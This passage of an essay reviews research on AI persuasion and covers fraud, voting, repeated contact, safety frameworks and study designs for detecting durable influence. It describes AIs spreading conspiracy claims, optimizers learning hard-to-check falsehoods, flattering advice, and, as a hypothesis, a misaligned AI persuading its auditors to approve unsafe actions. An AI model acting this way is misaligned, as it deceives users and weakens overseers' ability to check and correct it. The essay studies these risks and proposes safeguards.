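Audiences can learn to resist a persuader only if they find out that it misled them. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people could barely tell. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that it had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was also linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

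An AI that misleads people can leave them with more trust in AI than one that corrects them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The AI argued for the theory with some people and against it with others, and it moved average belief substantially in both directions. People who heard it argue for the theory found it more informative and reported more trust in AI than people who heard it argue against the theory.

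A friendly style may make the problem worse. In a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people placed more trust in chatbots with a more conversational style, even when the chatbots gave badly wrong information (reported in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

These results undermine the assumption that people will soon stop responding to a misleading AI. People may never find out that flattering advice was wrong, and the same goes for false claims about immigration or a dietary supplement. An optimizer could therefore learn to make claims that are hard to check, because those claims keep persuading people.

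Outside help can counter false claims when experience does not. In the study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, later corrections reversed the false beliefs, and instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. Liao and Sundar found that tools for verifying answers made people more skeptical. But a company that profits from a false claim has little reason to provide corrections or verification tools.

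### When one action is enough

Some harms are complete before the victim learns anything. A person who sends money to a fraudster, gives away a password or votes because of a false story cannot undo the harm by becoming more skeptical the next day.

Persuasion can have lasting consequences even if its effect on people fades, as an experiment with real donations shows. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus, which they could keep or donate to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, people talked to a persuasive AI, a professional fundraiser or an AI that discussed a neutral topic (the control group). Compared with the control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to the persuasive AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a fundraiser. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable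 effect on donations. The charity still had the money from the first round, just as a fraudster would still have money taken from victims.

This is strong evidence that an AI can beat professionals at getting a small, immediate action, but weaker evidence about fraud. Participants had agreed to take part in a paid study and could lose at most £1, which went to a well-known charity. Someone asked to transfer their savings has more reason to hesitate. Google DeepMind's studies found that success at manipulating people in one area, such as finance, did not predict success in another, and that the AI was least effective on health.

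To affect a vote, persuasion has to last only until election day. Suppose a conversation shifts support for a candidate by 10 points and 40% of the shift remains after a month. A campaign that talks to people a month before the election still gets 4 points, and one that waits until the last week gets more. The main obstacle is getting voters to talk at all, since the policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and the participants were paid.

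### New audiences and returning customers

A persuader whose audience stops responding can move on to a new one. Suppose a fraud operation contacts 100,000 new people every day, and one in 500 pays. It reaches 50 million people in 500 days and finds 100,000 victims. Each victim has to fall for the trick only once, so the total stays the same even if they all learn to avoid it afterward.

People can also learn from news reports, banks and friends. If such warnings halve the response rate every 100 days, the number of victims falls to about 28,000. This is a large benefit, but the fraud still succeeds many times before the warnings catch up. If an optimizer finds a new trick whenever the old one weakens, the response rate may recover and the public has to start learning again. (All these numbers are invented.)

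Legitimate companies usually need the same customers to return, which gives them a commercial reason to lengthen the reward horizon, as Pinterest has begun to do. This makes it less safe to rely on an optimizer's short-sightedness. A longer horizon may also make the optimizer less deceptive, because a customer who discovers a lie may leave. The shopping assistant trained on simulated outcomes stopped gaining from false claims for a similar reason. But a longer horizon does not protect customers from deceptions they never discover.

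Frequent contact can also make up for fading. Suppose each conversation shifts an opinion by 10 points, and 40% of any accumulated shift remains a month later. With one conversation a month, the shift eventually varies between about 7 points just before a conversation and 17 points just after it:

shift before each conversation = 0.4 × (shift before the last one + 10)

A service that people use every month can therefore keep their opinions far from where they started, even though no single conversation has a very lasting effect. The calculation assumes that later conversations persuade as well as the first, but they may persuade less if people hear the same arguments again or already agree. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list this as a question for future research. *Talk2AI* (2026) has begun to collect the necessary data by having people discuss one subject with the same AI model in each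 of four weeks.

### Distrust that falls on honest senders

Even when people learn to resist, they may resist the wrong messages. Suppose one message in five is deceptive and people cannot tell which. If they respond by ignoring 30% of all messages, they ignore four honest messages for every deceptive one. This protects them better from fraud but makes them more likely to miss a real warning from their bank.

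AI systems that give accurate information would also become less effective. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that researchers have used an AI chatbot to counter conspiracy theories that are still emerging. This method would lose much of its value if people stopped listening to all chatbots because some had misled them.

So far there is little sign of such general distrust. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that research has not found that labeling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. This is good for honest senders, but it also means that knowing they are dealing with an AI gives people little protection. Tools for checking particular claims seem better than general suspicion because they can preserve trust in accurate messages.

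### Which harms audience learning would stop

The next table applies these findings to several cases. The answers are judgments based on the evidence above, since nobody has tested most of these cases directly.

| Case | What the persuader needs | Would audience learning stop it? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payment | One transfer | Not for the first victims; warnings can protect others | Often after the money has gone |
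| Disclosed password | One reply | Not for that person, although security systems may limit the damage | Hours or days, if anyone notices |
| Vote | An opinion or intention that lasts until election day | Only if people discover the deception in time | Too late if the persuasion happens in the last days |
| Repeated sales of a disappointing product | The same customers buying again | Usually | After they have used it once or twice |
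| Lasting change in political opinion | A belief that survives for months | Learning may help little, but most of a single conversation's effect fades | Over half within a month in one study |
| Reliance on a flattering adviser | Continued trust | Often not, because the harm is hard to trace to the advice | Months, or never |
| Approval from people who oversee an AI | One important decision, or trust over many decisions | Only if someone checks the AI's claims independently | Possibly after the decision has taken effect |

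The reassuring argument applies best to repeated sales. It applies less well to fraud, which needs the victim to act only once, and to advice that people can't easily evaluate.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues raise the last case as a concern, in which an AI with goals its developers did not intend might persuade the people auditing it to approve something unsafe. They did not test this. Unlike a member of the public, an auditor has training, records and colleagues, but may also talk to the system often and have to make decisions that are hard to reverse.

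When researchers limited the AI to messages about as long as a debater's and made it reply about as slowly, it was no more persuasive than coached debaters. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. An organization could therefore require an AI to justify a proposal briefly, and could give its auditors time to check each claim. This might reduce the AI's advantage, though nobody has tried it with real auditors.

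### Persuasion in AI safety frameworks

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities and the precautions to take if a model acquires them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over its interactions with people, and could reasonably be expected to add severe harm on a large scale by doing so. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation is still at an early stage.

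If a model reaches the level, the company has to prepare a safety case before releasing the model to the public. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework also recommends protecting the model from theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, since a thief could remove its safeguards. Google DeepMind argues against more expensive protection on the grounds that manipulation does its harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

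Like the reassuring argument, this is reasonable for gradual changes in political opinion but not for a fraud that takes minutes. Even so, Google DeepMind recommends the same security level for manipulation as for its thresholds on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. The definition may be a bigger problem, because a system that gets people to make harmful payments without changing their beliefs much might not meet it, even if the total losses were large.

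Google DeepMind measures both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether they work. According to King, models used the most manipulative tactics when researchers explicitly told them to. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter frontierrisk, describes the latest version of the framework as an improvement that still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

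OpenAI, by contrast, dropped its persuasion category in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three other categories. In the original framework, the highest threshold for persuasion was the ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it planned to address them through other measures, including its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

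The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found this reasoning unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He also reported a recommendation from o3, an OpenAI model, to restore persuasion at least as a subject of research. He wrote that society may need to respond to some kinds of persuasion, but that this does not remove OpenAI's own responsibility. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe thought that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory matter (Fortune, 2025).

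Fortune also reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. A sales agent trained on purchases is usually a fine-tuned model. A developer could test a general model and find it acceptable, and another company could then train it to sell and make it more persuasive.

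Other developers do include persuasion. A framework published on METR's website (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. METR is an organization that evaluates AI systems. Testing for manipulation before release is useful, but it won't show what a model learns later from millions of customers.

### How to detect durable influence

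A company could test whether commercial training produces durable influence by extending the randomized test of sales agents outlined earlier. It would include several versions of the agent with increasing amounts of training on purchases, then stop all contact and measure customers' beliefs months later. If the more heavily trained versions sell more but don't change these later beliefs more, the reassuring argument holds for that agent. If the later change in belief grows along with sales, the training has also increased the agent's ability to change beliefs.

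A belief survey alone could miss some forms of influence, so the company should combine several measurements:

| Measurement | Result that would suggest durable influence |
|---|---|
| A survey by a separate organization at least six months after the last contact | People who had the trained agent still hold different beliefs |
| A new choice that no agent tries to influence | They still choose what the agent promoted |
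| An accurate correction of a false claim | The belief survives or later returns |
| Advice from the same agent on an unrelated subject | They follow it more readily, even when it is wrong |
| Different numbers of conversations, assigned at random | The effect after six months grows with the number |

A separate organization should run the survey because people may otherwise remember what the agent wanted them to say. The survey should cover broader beliefs as well as the product, since an agent that sells water filters, for example, might leave people convinced that their tap water is dangerous.

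The study also has to be large. Suppose people's answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 after allowing for their earlier opinions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 points between two versions, the company needs

16 × (20 / 2)² = 1,600 people per group

If only 40% of participants answer the survey after six months, the study has to start with 4,000 people per group. (The standard deviation and response rate are invented.) With 400 answers per group, it could reliably detect only differences of at least 4 points, about twice the effect that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found after five to ten months. Finding no difference in a study of that size would be weak evidence that the agent had no lasting influence.
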